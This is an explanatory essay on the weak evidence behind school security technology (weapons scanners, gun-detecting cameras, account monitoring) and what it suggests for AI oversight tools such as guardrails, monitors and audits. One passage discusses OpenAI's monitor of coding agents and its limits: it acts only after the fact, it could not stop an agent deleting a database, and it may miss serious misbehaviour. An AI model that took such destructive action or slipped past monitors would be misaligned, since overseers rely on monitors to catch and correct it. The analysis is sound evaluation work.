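# Why institutions buy unproven safety technology, and what that predicts for AI oversight tools

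## What is being sold, and what would count as proof that it works?

Safety technology is equipment or software that an institution buys mainly to prevent, detect or limit harm. Schools in the United States spend billions of dollars a year on security, including weapons scanners at the door and software that checks what students type. In a younger market, organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems buy AI oversight tools, which are products and services that filter, watch or examine those systems. Buyers in both markets have to decide, usually on thin evidence, whether a product prevents something that might never have happened anyway. Researchers and journalists have followed school officials through that decision for years. The AI market is too young to have such a long record, so much of what one can say about it rests on comparison.

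### What schools buy

Of the school products, student-account monitoring would come into play first. About 1,500 districts use software from one company, Gaggle Safety Management, to scan what some 6 million students write and search for on school laptops and accounts. An algorithm flags possible signs of self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to reviewers at the company, who alert the school if they think the matter is serious and telephone if the danger looks imminent (Bryan and Lurye, 2025, *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*). The Vancouver district in Washington state pays $328,036 for three years of monitoring, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor.

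Walk-through weapons scanners at school entrances let students pass between sensors without emptying their pockets, while software tries to distinguish weapons from harmless items such as laptops and water bottles. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, accused Evolv Technologies of overstating what its Evolv Express scanner could do. At the time, the scanner was in more than 800 schools across 40 states. Evolv had insisted that Express was not just a metal detector, but the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, alleges that it detects only metal.

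Gun-detecting cameras are security cameras with image-recognition software that raises an alert when a gun comes into view. The software can't detect a gun inside a backpack, as CBS News notes in *Inside the $3 billion school security industry as deadly shootings continue*. According to News From The States, the technology companies warn that the software needs a strong human element and other layers of security.

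The remaining products mostly act once an attack is under way. Gunshot sensors are microphones that pick up gunfire and alert police, as Briefly's *School security industry may be booming* explains. A panic button sends a silent alarm straight to law enforcement; some versions hang round a teacher's neck or clip to a badge. Response drones wait in the school until a remote pilot launches them at an attacker. The ones in CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* fly down hallways at up to 50 miles per hour, with pilots in Austin, Texas, steering them. At Deltona High School in Florida the supplier aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to Roebuck (2026), in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*

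The best recent figures on current use come from a survey that the EdWeek Research Center ran between March and May 2026. *See Which Safety Technologies Schools Are Betting On* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the most common product was a chemical and acoustic sensor for bathrooms and locker rooms, which 31% of the administrators who answered had. AI software that monitors cameras for threats or fights was next at 25%, followed by passive weapons screening at 21% and wearable panic alarms for staff at 19%. These numbers are rough because only 157 people answered the question (116 district leaders and 41 principals). Even a perfectly random sample of that size would leave each percentage uncertain by six or seven points either way. A district leader can also truthfully answer yes when only one school in the district has the product.

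Federal surveys are larger but older. *Safety and Security Practices at Public Schools* (2024), from NCES, the government's education statistics office, reports that 93% of public schools had security cameras in 2021–22, up from 61% twelve years earlier, and that only 2% did daily metal-detector checks. By November 2022, 43% of schools had panic buttons or silent alarms linked to police, according to American School & University's *Federal statistics show that schools are bolstering security efforts* (2023). Because so many schools already have cameras, a vendor of gun-detecting software can sell to nearly every public school without installing any.

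The usual estimate of the school security market, from the research firm Omdia, is about $4 billion. Michigan Public's *The school shooting industry is worth billions* gives the figure as "as much as $4 billion", so it is closer to a ceiling than a midpoint. KERA News (2025) found estimates from $1 billion to more than $3 billion a year. The estimates probably differ largely because they count different things. Omdia's narrower tally, in the Security Industry Association's *Physical Security Vertical Market Assessment* (2021), covers only physical equipment, for colleges as well as schools, and comes to $716 million in 2020. A drone company's chief executive told Von Quednow, in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, that annual spending is $3–4 billion, but that includes police officers stationed in schools. The Urban Institute, a think tank, put the cost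 of those officers alone at $2.62 billion in 2023. If both figures are right, devices and software account for at most about a third of the total.

### What buyers of AI oversight tools get

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks what breaks a policy. Suppose a bank's chatbot drafts a reply that contains another customer's account number. The guardrail removes the number or stops the reply before the customer sees it. Guardrails are the most crowded part of the market. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who helps run a catalogue of AI security products, lists more than a hundred that cover such data. In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market*, Zeltser (2026) writes that these products are hard to tell apart because vendors name them after what they hope the products will do, and one demonstration can serve several sales pitches.

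A monitor watches an AI system at work and raises an alert when the system's behaviour looks wrong. OpenAI runs one on the AI agents that write code for its staff. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. OpenAI uses it in-house, but it is a useful example because the company published figures on it.

In an AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and issues a report or certificate. For instance, an employer might hire a firm to check whether its résumé-screening software passes men and women at similar rates, then show the firm's report to applicants or a regulator.

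### Three levels of proof

At a minimum, a vendor who says that a product works is claiming good technical performance, meaning that in a test the product detects what it should and stays silent when it should. The detection rate is the share of real threats that set off an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. A buyer needs both numbers, because anyone can raise the detection rate by increasing the sensitivity, which also raises the false-alarm rate. The FTC's complaint describes a case from October 2022 in which an Evolv scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate went to 50%.

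With AI, people also have to agree on what the product should catch before they can score it. They can easily agree on whether an object is a knife, but whether a chatbot's answer breaks a policy depends on what the policy says. Zeltser quotes another security writer, Frank Wang, whose view is that the industry has not yet worked out which guardrails it should enforce.

A harder standard is that the device works reliably on site, with real crowds and staff on an ordinary day. Somebody has to put it in the right place, switch it on and act on its alerts. A high school in Newport News, Virginia, owned metal detectors in 2021 that may have been excellent, but they were off on the morning a student opened fire. Administrators told CNN that they used the machines only for random spot checks because daily screening caused bottlenecks.

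Effectiveness, meaning how much the product reduces harm compared with not using it, is harder still to establish. Bench testing cannot supply that comparison. A researcher needs a comparison group, such as similar schools that did not buy the product, and enough incidents to detect a difference between the groups. Good results at the lower levels do not guarantee that a product reduces harm, because an attacker who knows about the scanner can use another door. A mediocre scanner, on the other hand, might still deter some students from bringing a gun. The drone company's chief executive similarly suggests that having drones on campus could deter attackers.

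The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 shows how far apart these levels can be. The district had spent about $1 million on gun-detecting software from Omnilert. A 17-year-old killed one classmate, wounded another and then shot himself, and the software gave no warning. CNN's Musa reported that district officials said he was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. In a later statement to WPLN News, Omnilert said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. One was in the cafeteria, where the shooting happened, but it pointed at another part of the room. The software did raise an alert from that camera when police arrived with guns drawn.

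Omnilert cites the police alert as proof that its system was "fully functional". The company is defending a lawsuit by the wounded student, and a few alerts on police guns do not establish a detection rate. If the software does recognise guns well, it passed at the level of technical performance but failed on site, and it prevented nothing that day. Better placement might not have changed the outcome much either. Omnilert understands that the student kept the gun hidden until the shooting. If so, even a perfect detector of visible guns would have had almost no time to help. The software's effect across all the schools that use it cannot be measured from one shooting, but this case shows how a detector can recognise guns without reducing the harm they cause.

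OpenAI's monitor could follow the same pattern. According to IT Brief UK, it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported through internal channels, and it found others besides. That is encouraging, but the comparison cannot reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed. A larger gap is that the monitor checks an agent's work after the agent has acted, so even perfect detection would not stop an agent from deleting a database. People may then be able to restore the data or correct the agent, but OpenAI's figures do not measure that benefit. They count alerts. There were about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from staff who were deliberately provoking the system, and no real conversations were flagged at the highest level. That zero could mean that no agent seriously misbehaved, or that the monitor could not recognise serious misbehaviour.

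### What "unproven" means

A product is unproven when it lacks evidence at the level its seller or buyer claims for it. Showing that a product does not work is different, and requires a study capable of finding an effect and a result that rules out any effect worth having.

Student-account monitoring is unproven in this sense. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it measurably lowers suicide rates or reduces violence, and they cite a 2023 RAND study that found "scant evidence" of benefits or risks. Some individual stories suggest that it helps. In one district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a trafficking victim used the software to reach staff, knowing that an adult would read the messages. Officials in Owasso, Oklahoma, believe the software has saved lives, and they could be right, but they say they don't measure whether it works. Response drones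 are similarly unproven, and the company that sells them more or less agrees. It has applied for grants to evaluate them and would like to see a peer-reviewed study.

The wording of a claim determines what can refute it. The FTC alleged that Evolv advertised a scanner that would detect all weapons, and one missed knife would refute that claim. But a missed knife tells us very little about whether schools with scanners have fewer stabbings. Single successes and failures make the news, but they are generally weak evidence. In October 2026, Kalamazoo Public Schools in Michigan said that its weapons-detection system had not gone off when a student brought in a loaded gun (Escalante and White, *Kalamazoo Public Schools*, 2026). Two weeks later, KLIF's *Gun Found At McKinney High* (2026) described an Evolv system in Texas that did detect a student's gun. Both kinds of story would appear whether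 scanners caught nine guns in ten or one in ten.

### Why buyers look at other things

Economists call a product a credence good if the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, since a driver whose car now runs well still does not know whether it needed the new part. By contrast, buyers can judge a desk before paying for it and a canteen lunch after eating it.

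Much of what safety technology promises is hard to verify, even after a school has bought it. A principal learns within a week how long the queue for a weapons scanner is and how many laptops set it off. But the principal can't tell whether the scanner makes a shooting less likely, because most schools go most years without a shooting, with or without a scanner. Even a shooting may not settle the question. After the Antioch shooting, the district and Omnilert gave different reasons why Omnilert's software had missed the gun. The district put the software on more cameras and added Evolv's system in all its middle and high schools.

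Buyers who cannot observe results may rely on other people's purchases instead. In 2023 the school board in Louisville, Kentucky, voted 6–1 for an $11.7 million, two-year contract with an Evolv partner. After news of an FTC inquiry, Evolv told the local public radio station (LPM, 2023) that its customers were experienced security professionals, that many ran their own tests, and that their decision to install the system should count in its favour. Such decisions are some evidence, but they are only as informative as the testing behind them. If each district is reassured by the previous one's contract, a long list of customers may reflect only a few trials.

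AI oversight tools are credence goods too, though perhaps less completely. A company can see what its guardrail blocked but may never learn what got through. It can, however, test the guardrail with thousands of hostile prompts in an afternoon, while a school can't run the equivalent test with armed intruders. Zeltser advises buyers to try a few products in their own environment, because products of the same type differ more in operation than in demonstrations. Audits are harder to test. Someone who relies on an audit certificate usually sees the conclusion but little of the work, and would have to repeat much of the examination to find out whether the auditor did it well.

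## Does school security technology make schools safer?

Nobody knows whether most of the products schools now buy make them safer. Researchers have seldom compared schools that use a product with similar schools that do not, partly because serious attacks are rare. Most of their comparisons cover older measures such as metal detectors, ordinary cameras and armed guards, some of which seem to help a little and others not at all. The AI products have a record of individual successes and failures, but no controlled studies.

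### Reviews of the research

Two reviews completed in 2016 for the US Department of Justice, one by the RAND Corporation and one by Johns Hopkins University, concluded that schools had adopted safety technology without rigorous research into whether it worked, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Using Technology to Prevent Violence in Schools* (2017). RAND's researchers wanted products tested in real schools, where human error and the surroundings can affect how well the products work. The Johns Hopkins team, which reviewed technology ranging from lighting to weapons detection, found many guides to help administrators choose a product, but often nobody had evaluated the guides either.

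Almost a decade later, Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues looked for American studies of ways to keep weapons out of schools (*Securing schools, protecting minds*, 2025). They searched six databases for articles published since 2005 and found 1,220. They read ten in full and kept two. Of the other eight, five did not report on an intervention.

More than two studies of school security exist, but Stilwell and colleagues counted only peer-reviewed work that measured weapon carrying, which excludes government reports and studies of, for example, cameras and fights. *Individual, Institutional, and Community Sources of School Violence*, a federally funded meta-analysis, pooled far more research on the factors associated with school violence. It found no association between any type of violence and cameras, metal detectors or security officers. But Viano's *Hardening Schools, Targeting Students* cites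 a 2016 review of 32 studies with stronger designs, in which visible security sometimes led to fewer students becoming victims.

The type of study may explain part of that difference. Most research on school security compares schools at a single moment, and schools with more trouble tend to buy more security. If metal detectors brought a violent school down to the level of a calm school that had none, this kind of comparison would find equal violence at both, and the detectors would appear to have done nothing. A finding of "no association" is therefore weaker evidence against a product than it sounds, and studies that follow schools over time deserve more weight.

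### Metal detectors

The best evidence in favour of any device comes from Florida. In the 1998–99 school year, Miami-Dade County began mandatory random metal detector searches of students, while neighbouring Broward County did not. Bhatt and Davis (2018), in *The Impact of Random Metal Detector Searches on Contraband Possession*, used a survey that asks teenagers about risky behaviour to compare Miami-Dade with Broward, which served as the comparison group. Stilwell and colleagues write that this study had no comparison group, but they also describe its estimates as difference-in-differences, a method that needs one.

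The method subtracts the change in Broward from the change in Miami. In an invented example, the share of students who carried a weapon to school falls from 10% to 6% in Miami and from 10% to 8% in Broward. Two points of Miami's fall would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining two are the estimated effect of the searches. The subtraction matters because the "before" surveys ran from 1993 to 1997 and the "after" surveys from 1999 to 2007. The Columbine High School massacre in April 1999 could have changed what students did in both counties.

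Bhatt and Davis found that the searches made Miami students less likely to bring weapons to school. Students there also reported fewer offers of illegal drugs, and fewer of them skipped school because they felt unsafe. This is reasonable evidence that the searches worked as intended. But the study compared only two counties, so anything else that changed only in Miami would look like an effect of the searches. The results also rely on students' own reports, and students who faced searches may have become less willing to admit to carrying a weapon. Fewer weapons in school also doesn't necessarily mean fewer injuries, although it seems unlikely to do harm.

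Los Angeles had a similar policy and kept logs of its searches. Staff searched individual students an estimated 105,366 times over two school years, from 2013 to 2015, and found 86 weapons, none of them guns, according to *Here to Learn*, by the civil-liberties group ACLU SoCal. That is about one weapon for every 1,200 searches. ACLU SoCal concludes that the policy does not deter students from bringing weapons.

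The logs alone can't show whether the searches worked, because a search policy that deterred almost everyone would also find almost nothing. But the searches may have missed weapons. Stilwell and colleagues cite national data in which about 6% of high-school students reported carrying a weapon at school in the past 30 days. Even if each of them did so on only one school day that month, about 0.3% of students would be armed on an average day. The Los Angeles searches found weapons on 0.08%. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different places and years. Los Angeles students may have carried fewer weapons than the national average, perhaps because of the searches, or staff may have overlooked some.

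Metal detectors are also hard to study in isolation. The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) describes an analysis of two national datasets in which schools with metal detectors nearly always had cameras and security staff too. A researcher who finds less violence in such a school can't easily tell which of the three reduced it. Wilder Research (2021), an evaluation of safety practices for a Minnesota school district, reports from earlier studies that metal detector searches can lead to more punishment and to confrontations with students.

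A district can learn little from this research about the newer walk-through scanners that use software to detect weapons. Miami's students did not know when a search was coming, but students can plan around a scanner that stands at the same entrance every morning. Stilwell and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence that these scanners keep weapons out of schools.

### Anonymous tip lines

The second study that Stilwell and colleagues kept is about a reporting system rather than a detector. Students report concerns through an app, a website or a hotline, and counsellors at a crisis centre pass urgent tips to the school and the police at any hour. In *Firearm-Related Tips in a Statewide School Anonymous Reporting System*, Thulin, French and colleagues examined four years of tips from a southeastern state where every district used the system.

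Between 2019 and 2023 the system received 18,024 tips, of which 1,774 mentioned guns. Counsellors classed about half of the gun-related tips as threats to life. Most commonly, the school told the parents, and fewer than 2% of the gun-related tips led to a weapon being recovered. The paper credits the system with 109 "saves" of students in a suicidal crisis, 38 prevented acts of school violence and six averted school attacks over the same period.

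Those last figures depend on how the terms are defined. A case counts as an averted attack if the crisis centre was the first to hear of it, someone had made a spoken or written threat against a school, and that person had access to a weapon. A teenager who made an angry threat online and whose parents owned a gun could be counted without having planned an attack. The definitions come from Sandy Hook Promise, the charity behind the system, and three of the five authors list the charity's foundation as an affiliation. They declared no conflicts of interest.

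Preventing even one real attack among the six would be a large benefit. But the study has no comparison group, so we can't know from it how many of these students would otherwise have told a teacher, or how many of the threats would have come to nothing. Thulin and colleagues did not set out to answer those questions. Their paper describes what students report and what adults do about it, and it makes a good case that students will use such a system for serious matters.

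### Cameras, guards and locks

Ordinary security cameras have been tested more fairly than most products. Fisher, Higgins and Homer followed 850 schools across two rounds of a national survey and compared those that installed cameras with those that did not. They found no effect on crimes the school recorded, crimes it reported to the police, disturbances, or suspensions and other punishments that remove students from class. They got the same result when they ran the analysis in other ways.

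The study follows the same schools over time, which makes it better evidence than a one-time comparison. Cameras may still deter some crimes and reveal others, leaving the recorded total unchanged. Many cameras may also not work properly. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant, says in *Security Cameras Are Everywhere in Schools. Do They Work?* (Prothero, 2025) that cameras can fall into disrepair when districts don't budget for maintenance. Cameras can also help staff work out who started a fight, even if they don't prevent fights. But districts have little reason to expect cameras to reduce everyday crime.

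Armed guards and police officers compete with security technology for the same money, and researchers have studied them more. A team from the University at Albany and RAND found that police officers stationed in schools modestly reduced some violence. Peetz Stephens (2023) reports that the officers did not prevent school shootings and that their presence was associated with disproportionate discipline of boys, Black students and disabled students. Undark's *Are Schools With Armed Police Actually Safer?* (2024) reports that other researchers have found no effect even on day-to-day crime. Lucy Sorensen, one of the Albany researchers, was more cautious when Undark asked about shootings, saying "we don't know" whether officers prevent them. Her answer is probably the better summary, since a study can miss an effect on something so rare.

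In *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries*, Peterson, Densley and Erickson examined whether armed guards reduce casualties once an attack begins. They collected every recorded case from 1980 to 2019 in which someone intentionally shot people in a school building during the school day, or came heavily armed and intending to fire indiscriminately. After they adjusted for the type of school and other factors, the death rate was almost three times as high where an armed guard was present.

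This finding does not prove that guards cause deaths. Schools that expect trouble may be more likely to hire guards, and the adjustments may not fully account for that. The study also leaves out attacks that guards deterred, since those leave no record. Still, if guards greatly reduced deaths in school shootings, forty years of cases would probably show some sign of it, and Peterson and colleagues found none.

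Evidence from past attacks gives some support for locked doors. The National Academies committee cites research finding that no shooter has breached a locked door, and a randomised trial in which people under stress found push-button locks easier to use than keyed locks. The trial is a good test of how well a lock performs, but it doesn't show how many lives a lock saves. Security Sales & Integration's *Texas State University Releases Research on School Active Shooters* (2026) covers a study of doors and access control in 54 attacks since 2000. The university's researchers attributed many failures to preventable gaps in daily procedure and maintenance. They worked with the Security Industry Association, whose members sell access-control equipment, but this finding does little to promote sales, since a school can close many of those gaps without buying anything.

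Locked doors also have limits. In August 2025, an attacker at a Catholic school in Minneapolis found the church doors locked during a service and instead fired through the stained-glass windows, killing two children and wounding 27 other people. The locks may have prevented more casualties by keeping the attacker outside, but there is no way to check.

### The effect of several measures together

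Most schools buy several security products, so some researchers have studied them in combination. Tanner-Smith, Fisher and colleagues (2018) found that high-school students were less likely to experience property crime where schools combined several security measures. Most of the other combinations they examined were associated with worse safety. This may be partly because unsafe schools buy more security.

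Heavy surveillance may also harm students in ways that crime counts don't measure. Jabbari and Johnson, whose study WashU describes, found that students at high-surveillance schools were more likely to be suspended, even after controlling for misbehaviour and disorder. Maths scores and college enrolment were also lower, including among students who had never been suspended. Black students were four times as likely to attend a high-surveillance school. As with the studies of violence, the schools may have differed in ways the data did not capture, so it is unclear how much of the difference in suspensions, scores and enrolment was caused by surveillance.

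In the most ambitious study so far, Charles Branas and Sonali Rajan of Columbia University identified all 324 public schools that had a shooting between 2015 and 2023 and compared their security with that of similar schools that had none. This is a case-control study, a design epidemiologists use for rare diseases. Researchers start with the shootings and look back, instead of waiting for shootings to occur in a sample of schools. If security measures prevented shootings, they should be more common in the schools that had no shooting.

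Branas told Columbia Magazine in 2026 that the measures taken together "seem to do little, if anything, to prevent shootings", though he added that some might still have value (*What Will It Take to Prevent School Shootings?*). His team had seen the data, but he gave this summary before the papers came out and without the numbers that would show how large a benefit the study can rule out. *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics* set out the team's plan in advance, so readers will be able to check whether the papers test what the researchers meant to test.

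A study in Virginia may give a firmer answer on everyday safety. The state scores schools' applications for security-equipment grants and funds those above a cut-off. Schools just above and just below the cut-off should be similar except for the funding, so a later difference between them is probably due to the equipment. Samantha Viano leads the project with a $1.7 million federal grant, according to George Mason University's *DOJ grant supports study of the effects of school security equipment* (2025). The researchers have linked ten years of grant records to data on discipline, achievement and contact with juvenile courts. When they presented the design in April 2026, in *Using Quasi-experimental Methods to Understand the Effects of School Security Investments*, they had checked that the method was workable but did not yet have results.

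### Software that monitors student accounts

Nobody has published a controlled study of whether scanning students' accounts prevents suicide or violence. RAND's 2023 report on the software drew largely on interviews with people with experience of it, some of whom described alerts that had led adults to a student in danger. These accounts make it likely that the software sometimes helps, but a district can't use them to estimate how many students in danger the software misses, or how often a friend or teacher would have noticed anyway.

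As with the tip line, each alert that ends with a student in counselling looks like a success. A company can add up these alerts and claim to have saved many lives without looking at any district that does not use the software.

Algorithms that flag students can also do harm. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* describes a Florida district that shared grades and attendance records with the police, who used them to make a list of potential future criminals. Some of the students on it had done nothing wrong. The school board ended the arrangement after a coalition of 30 organisations objected. The programme used school records rather than private messages, so it is not direct evidence about account monitoring, but a false alarm from monitoring could have similar consequences if it reached the police.

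### AI gun detection

There are no controlled studies of gun detection, so districts have to rely on what has happened in the field. In 2025, police handcuffed a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after software connected to the school's cameras mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun (TechSpot, *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector*, 2026). The principal told families in a letter that the district's security department had reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal had also reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

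Companies that sell gun detection software recommend human review as a safeguard against false alarms. In Baltimore County, the software mistook a teenager's snack for a gun, and armed officers confronted the teenager even though human reviewers had caught the error. The most dangerous part of the incident was that the alert reached people the correction did not. A test of the software alone would have recorded one false alarm, and a test of the human review would have recorded a success, but neither would have detected this problem.

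The system failed in the opposite way in the Antioch High School shooting in Nashville, where the cameras never captured the student's gun. To work out how often the software makes either mistake, a district would need to know how many guns passed in front of the cameras and how many alerts came from phones, umbrellas and crisp packets.

Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania came closer to a proper trial when it tested Wi-AI, a product that uses Wi-Fi signals rather than cameras to look for concealed weapons. Sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and software looks for patterns that suggest a weapon. After months of testing, the system still confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. By November 2026, the school had switched it off.

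The Hempfield district had hoped Wi-AI would be 95% accurate, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said it was "not near 95%". Even that target may have been too low. If 95% accuracy meant a false alarm for one harmless student in twenty, a school of 1,000 students would have about 50 false alarms every morning. CurvePoint, Wi-AI's maker, said Hempfield was a test site rather than a working installation and blamed "environmental challenges" for the unreliable results.

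The new detector performed badly, but the school went about buying it fairly well. It tried the detector on real students, kept its existing walk-through detector in the meantime, and will get its money back. Holtzman is open to testing the technology again. The pilot didn't test whether a working version would reduce violence, but it kept the district from relying on a detector that couldn't distinguish weapons from water bottles.

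### What schools that had shootings think

In 2018 the Washington Post sent a survey to 79 schools that had experienced a shooting since the Sandy Hook massacre in 2012, and 34 replied. Nearly half of those said that nothing could have prevented the shooting. Only one suggested that any kind of safety technology might have made a difference, while several stressed that students need to trust staff enough to come forward.

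These schools had good reason to think hard about the question, and many already had extensive security when the shooting happened. But the Post's survey was biased because it included only schools where prevention had failed. A school where a locked door or a metal detector had stopped an attack would not have been on the list. Staff may also find it easier to believe that nothing would have helped. The replies are a reason not to expect much from the next purchase, but they can't show that technology never prevents a shooting.

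### Where each product stands

Each rating in the table applies to the main purpose for which schools buy that measure. "Evidence against" means that researchers looked for the intended benefit in a reasonable comparison and did not find it.

| Measure | Best evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random metal-detector searches | Bhatt and Davis: fewer students brought weapons, in a comparison of two counties | Some support |
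| Anonymous tip lines | Thulin and colleagues: students report serious threats; no comparison group | Some support, but weak |
| Door locks | Reviews of past attacks and a trial of ease of use | Some support, but weak |
| Police and armed guards | Modest reductions in some violence; no sign of fewer deaths in shootings | Mixed, with evidence of harm through discipline |
| Ordinary cameras | Fisher and colleagues: no change in crime or disturbances across 850 schools | Evidence against, for everyday crime |
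| AI weapons scanners | Individual finds and misses | None |
| Gun-detecting cameras | Individual alerts, misses and false alarms | None |
| Student-account monitoring | Interviews and individual cases | None |
| Response drones | Demonstrations by the company that sells them | None |

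## Why is it hard to test a product meant to stop rare attacks?

Nobody has published a controlled study of AI weapons scanners or gun-detecting cameras, partly because they are new. But older measures have been hard to test too. Jagdish Khubchandani of Ball State University and colleagues reviewed 18 years of research and found no evidence that any practice reduced gun violence in schools. Khubchandani suggested in Security Magazine's *Study* (2019) that shootings may be so rare that it is extremely difficult to prove any combination of measures effective.

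Politics also held the research back. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal public-health agency, from using its money to "advocate or promote gun control". Officials took this as a reason to fund almost no research on gun violence, and funding resumed only in 2020, according to Columbia Magazine. More funding helps, but researchers still have too few attacks to study.

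### Rare events need enormous samples

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a scanner halves the number of attacks. One group of schools gets the scanner, a second group goes without, and the researcher counts attacks in both for a year. Epidemiologists have a standard formula for how large the groups must be, which McGill University's *Sample Size Rates* gives in a general form. With the usual settings filled in, it is:

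schools per group = 7.84 × (r1 + r2) / (r1 − r2)²

Here r1 is the yearly number of attacks per school without the scanner, and r2 is the number with it. The denominator is the square of the effect the researcher hopes to see, so detecting a small effect takes far more schools than detecting a large one. The numerator accounts for chance, since the number of attacks would vary from year to year even if nothing had changed.

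The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Raising that chance to 90% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, the value used in *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens*, and requires about a third more schools.

Suppose one school in 1,000 has an attack each year and the scanner halves that rate. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0015 / 0.00000025, or about 47,000 schools in each group. The United States had 99,073 public schools in 2024–25, according to K-12 Dive. The trial would need nearly all of them for a year, and half of the schools in the trial would have to agree not to buy the scanner. A researcher could instead follow 4,700 schools in each group for ten years, which gives the same number of school-years.

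The real rate is lower than one in 1,000. The 324 schools in Branas and Rajan's Columbia study had shootings over a nine-year period, an average of 36 a year, or about one school in 2,750 each year. At that rate, each group in a trial would need about 129,000 school-years, so a trial that enrolled every public school in the country would last more than two and a half years.

The attacks that most worry parents are much rarer. The FBI counts "active shooter" incidents, in which someone is killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. NCES's *Violent Deaths at School and Away From School, and Active Shooter Incidents* (2024) lists 50 such incidents at elementary and secondary schools from 2000 to 2022, about two a year. Even if all 50 had happened at public schools, a trial in every public school would take about 43 years to show that a product halved them. If the product prevented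 only one attack in five, the trial would take seven and a half times as long.

A researcher can get more events by defining a shooting more broadly. For 2022, the K-12 School Shooting Database lists 305 shootings, while Education Week, which counts only cases where a bullet hits someone, lists 51 (both figures from LA School Report). But the broader count includes many shootings that a scanner at the door could not prevent. David Riedman, who runs the database, describes the seven from January 2026 in *80% decrease in school shootings* (2026). In one, somebody shot two students at a bus stop outside the school, and in another, a third-grader shot the window of a school bus. If a scanner could affect only a third of the shootings and halved those, the total would fall by a sixth. Detecting that drop would take eleven times as many schools as detecting a halving of the total.

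Comparing the same schools before and after they buy a product avoids the need for a second group, but the number of shootings changes too much for other reasons to show whether the product worked. Education Week (2024) counted 24 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2019, 10 in 2020, when the pandemic closed many schools, and 51 in 2022. By January 2026, the monthly total in Riedman's broader count was about 80% below its 2023 peak. Riedman has studied these shootings for years and doesn't know why they fell. The vendor of any product that schools installed in 2023 could claim credit for the drop, even if the product had no effect.

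### When weapons are rare, most alarms are false

The base rate is how common the threat is among everything a product checks. It largely determines whether staff should believe an alarm:

share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

In this formula, b is the base rate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. A scanner might detect 90% of weapons and give a false alarm for 5% of unarmed people. At a school where one person in 1,000 is armed, 0.09% of everyone who walks through would set off a real alarm and about 5% would set off a false one. Fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real, even though the scanner seems quite accurate.

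New York City police ran a public test of Evolv scanners in 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives, according to City & State's *The results are in! Evolv gun scanners recover zero guns in subways* (2024). The police did not mention finding any guns.

The police gave a false-alarm rate of 4.29%, which is 118 divided by 2,749. The usual definition leaves out the 12 people with knives and gives 4.31%. But an officer at the scanner needs to know how often an alarm means a weapon, and only 12 of the 130 alarms, or 9%, were real. Even 9% may be too high, because some of the knives may have been ordinary pocket knives. The police did not disclose whether any of them led to an arrest. amNewYork points out that it is also unclear whether the false alarms were for suspected knives or suspected guns.

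These figures support neither of the opposite conclusions people drew from them. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers in court, called the pilot "objectively a failure". According to Sommerfeldt's *NYC Evolv weapons scanner pilot in subways*, a hedge fund that had invested early in Evolv replied that the scanners "had zero guns pass thru". If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would have had about a 76% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The fund can't know that no guns got through, because the police figures don't cover weapons that failed to set off an alarm. Riders could also decline the scan and enter through another turnstile, which anyone with a gun had good reason to do.

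The pilot therefore measured false alarms reasonably well but gave almost no evidence of how well the scanner detects guns. Most field trials of detectors will have this problem because they involve thousands of harmless people and hardly any armed ones.

Even the low false-alarm rate may only reflect a low sensitivity setting. Donald Maye of IPVM, a surveillance-industry group that has independently tested Evolv's scanners, told Sommerfeldt that the police had probably set the sensitivity low because subway riders carry so much metal. A low setting risks missing some weapons, especially guns made of metals other than iron and steel.

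The table shows how changing the sensitivity might affect results when 10,000 people walk through a scanner and ten of them are armed. The detection rates are invented. The lowest false-alarm rate is close to the subway's, and the highest is the rate school officials reportedly got when they turned up the sensitivity of their Evolv scanner after a stabbing.

| Sensitivity | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Weapons missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
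|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 4% | 4 | 400 | 1.5% |
| Medium | 80% | 15% | 2 | 1,499 | 0.5% |
| High | 90% | 50% | 1 | 4,995 | 0.2% |

Raising the setting from low to high finds three more weapons and adds about 4,600 searches of unarmed people. Some schools might accept that for a week after a credible threat, but few could do it every morning. A vendor could also truthfully advertise the detection rate from the high setting and the false-alarm rate from the low one. Buyers should ask for both rates at the same setting, including when they buy monitors that look for rare misbehaviour by AI systems.

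### Deterrence is invisible, and buyers are not typical schools

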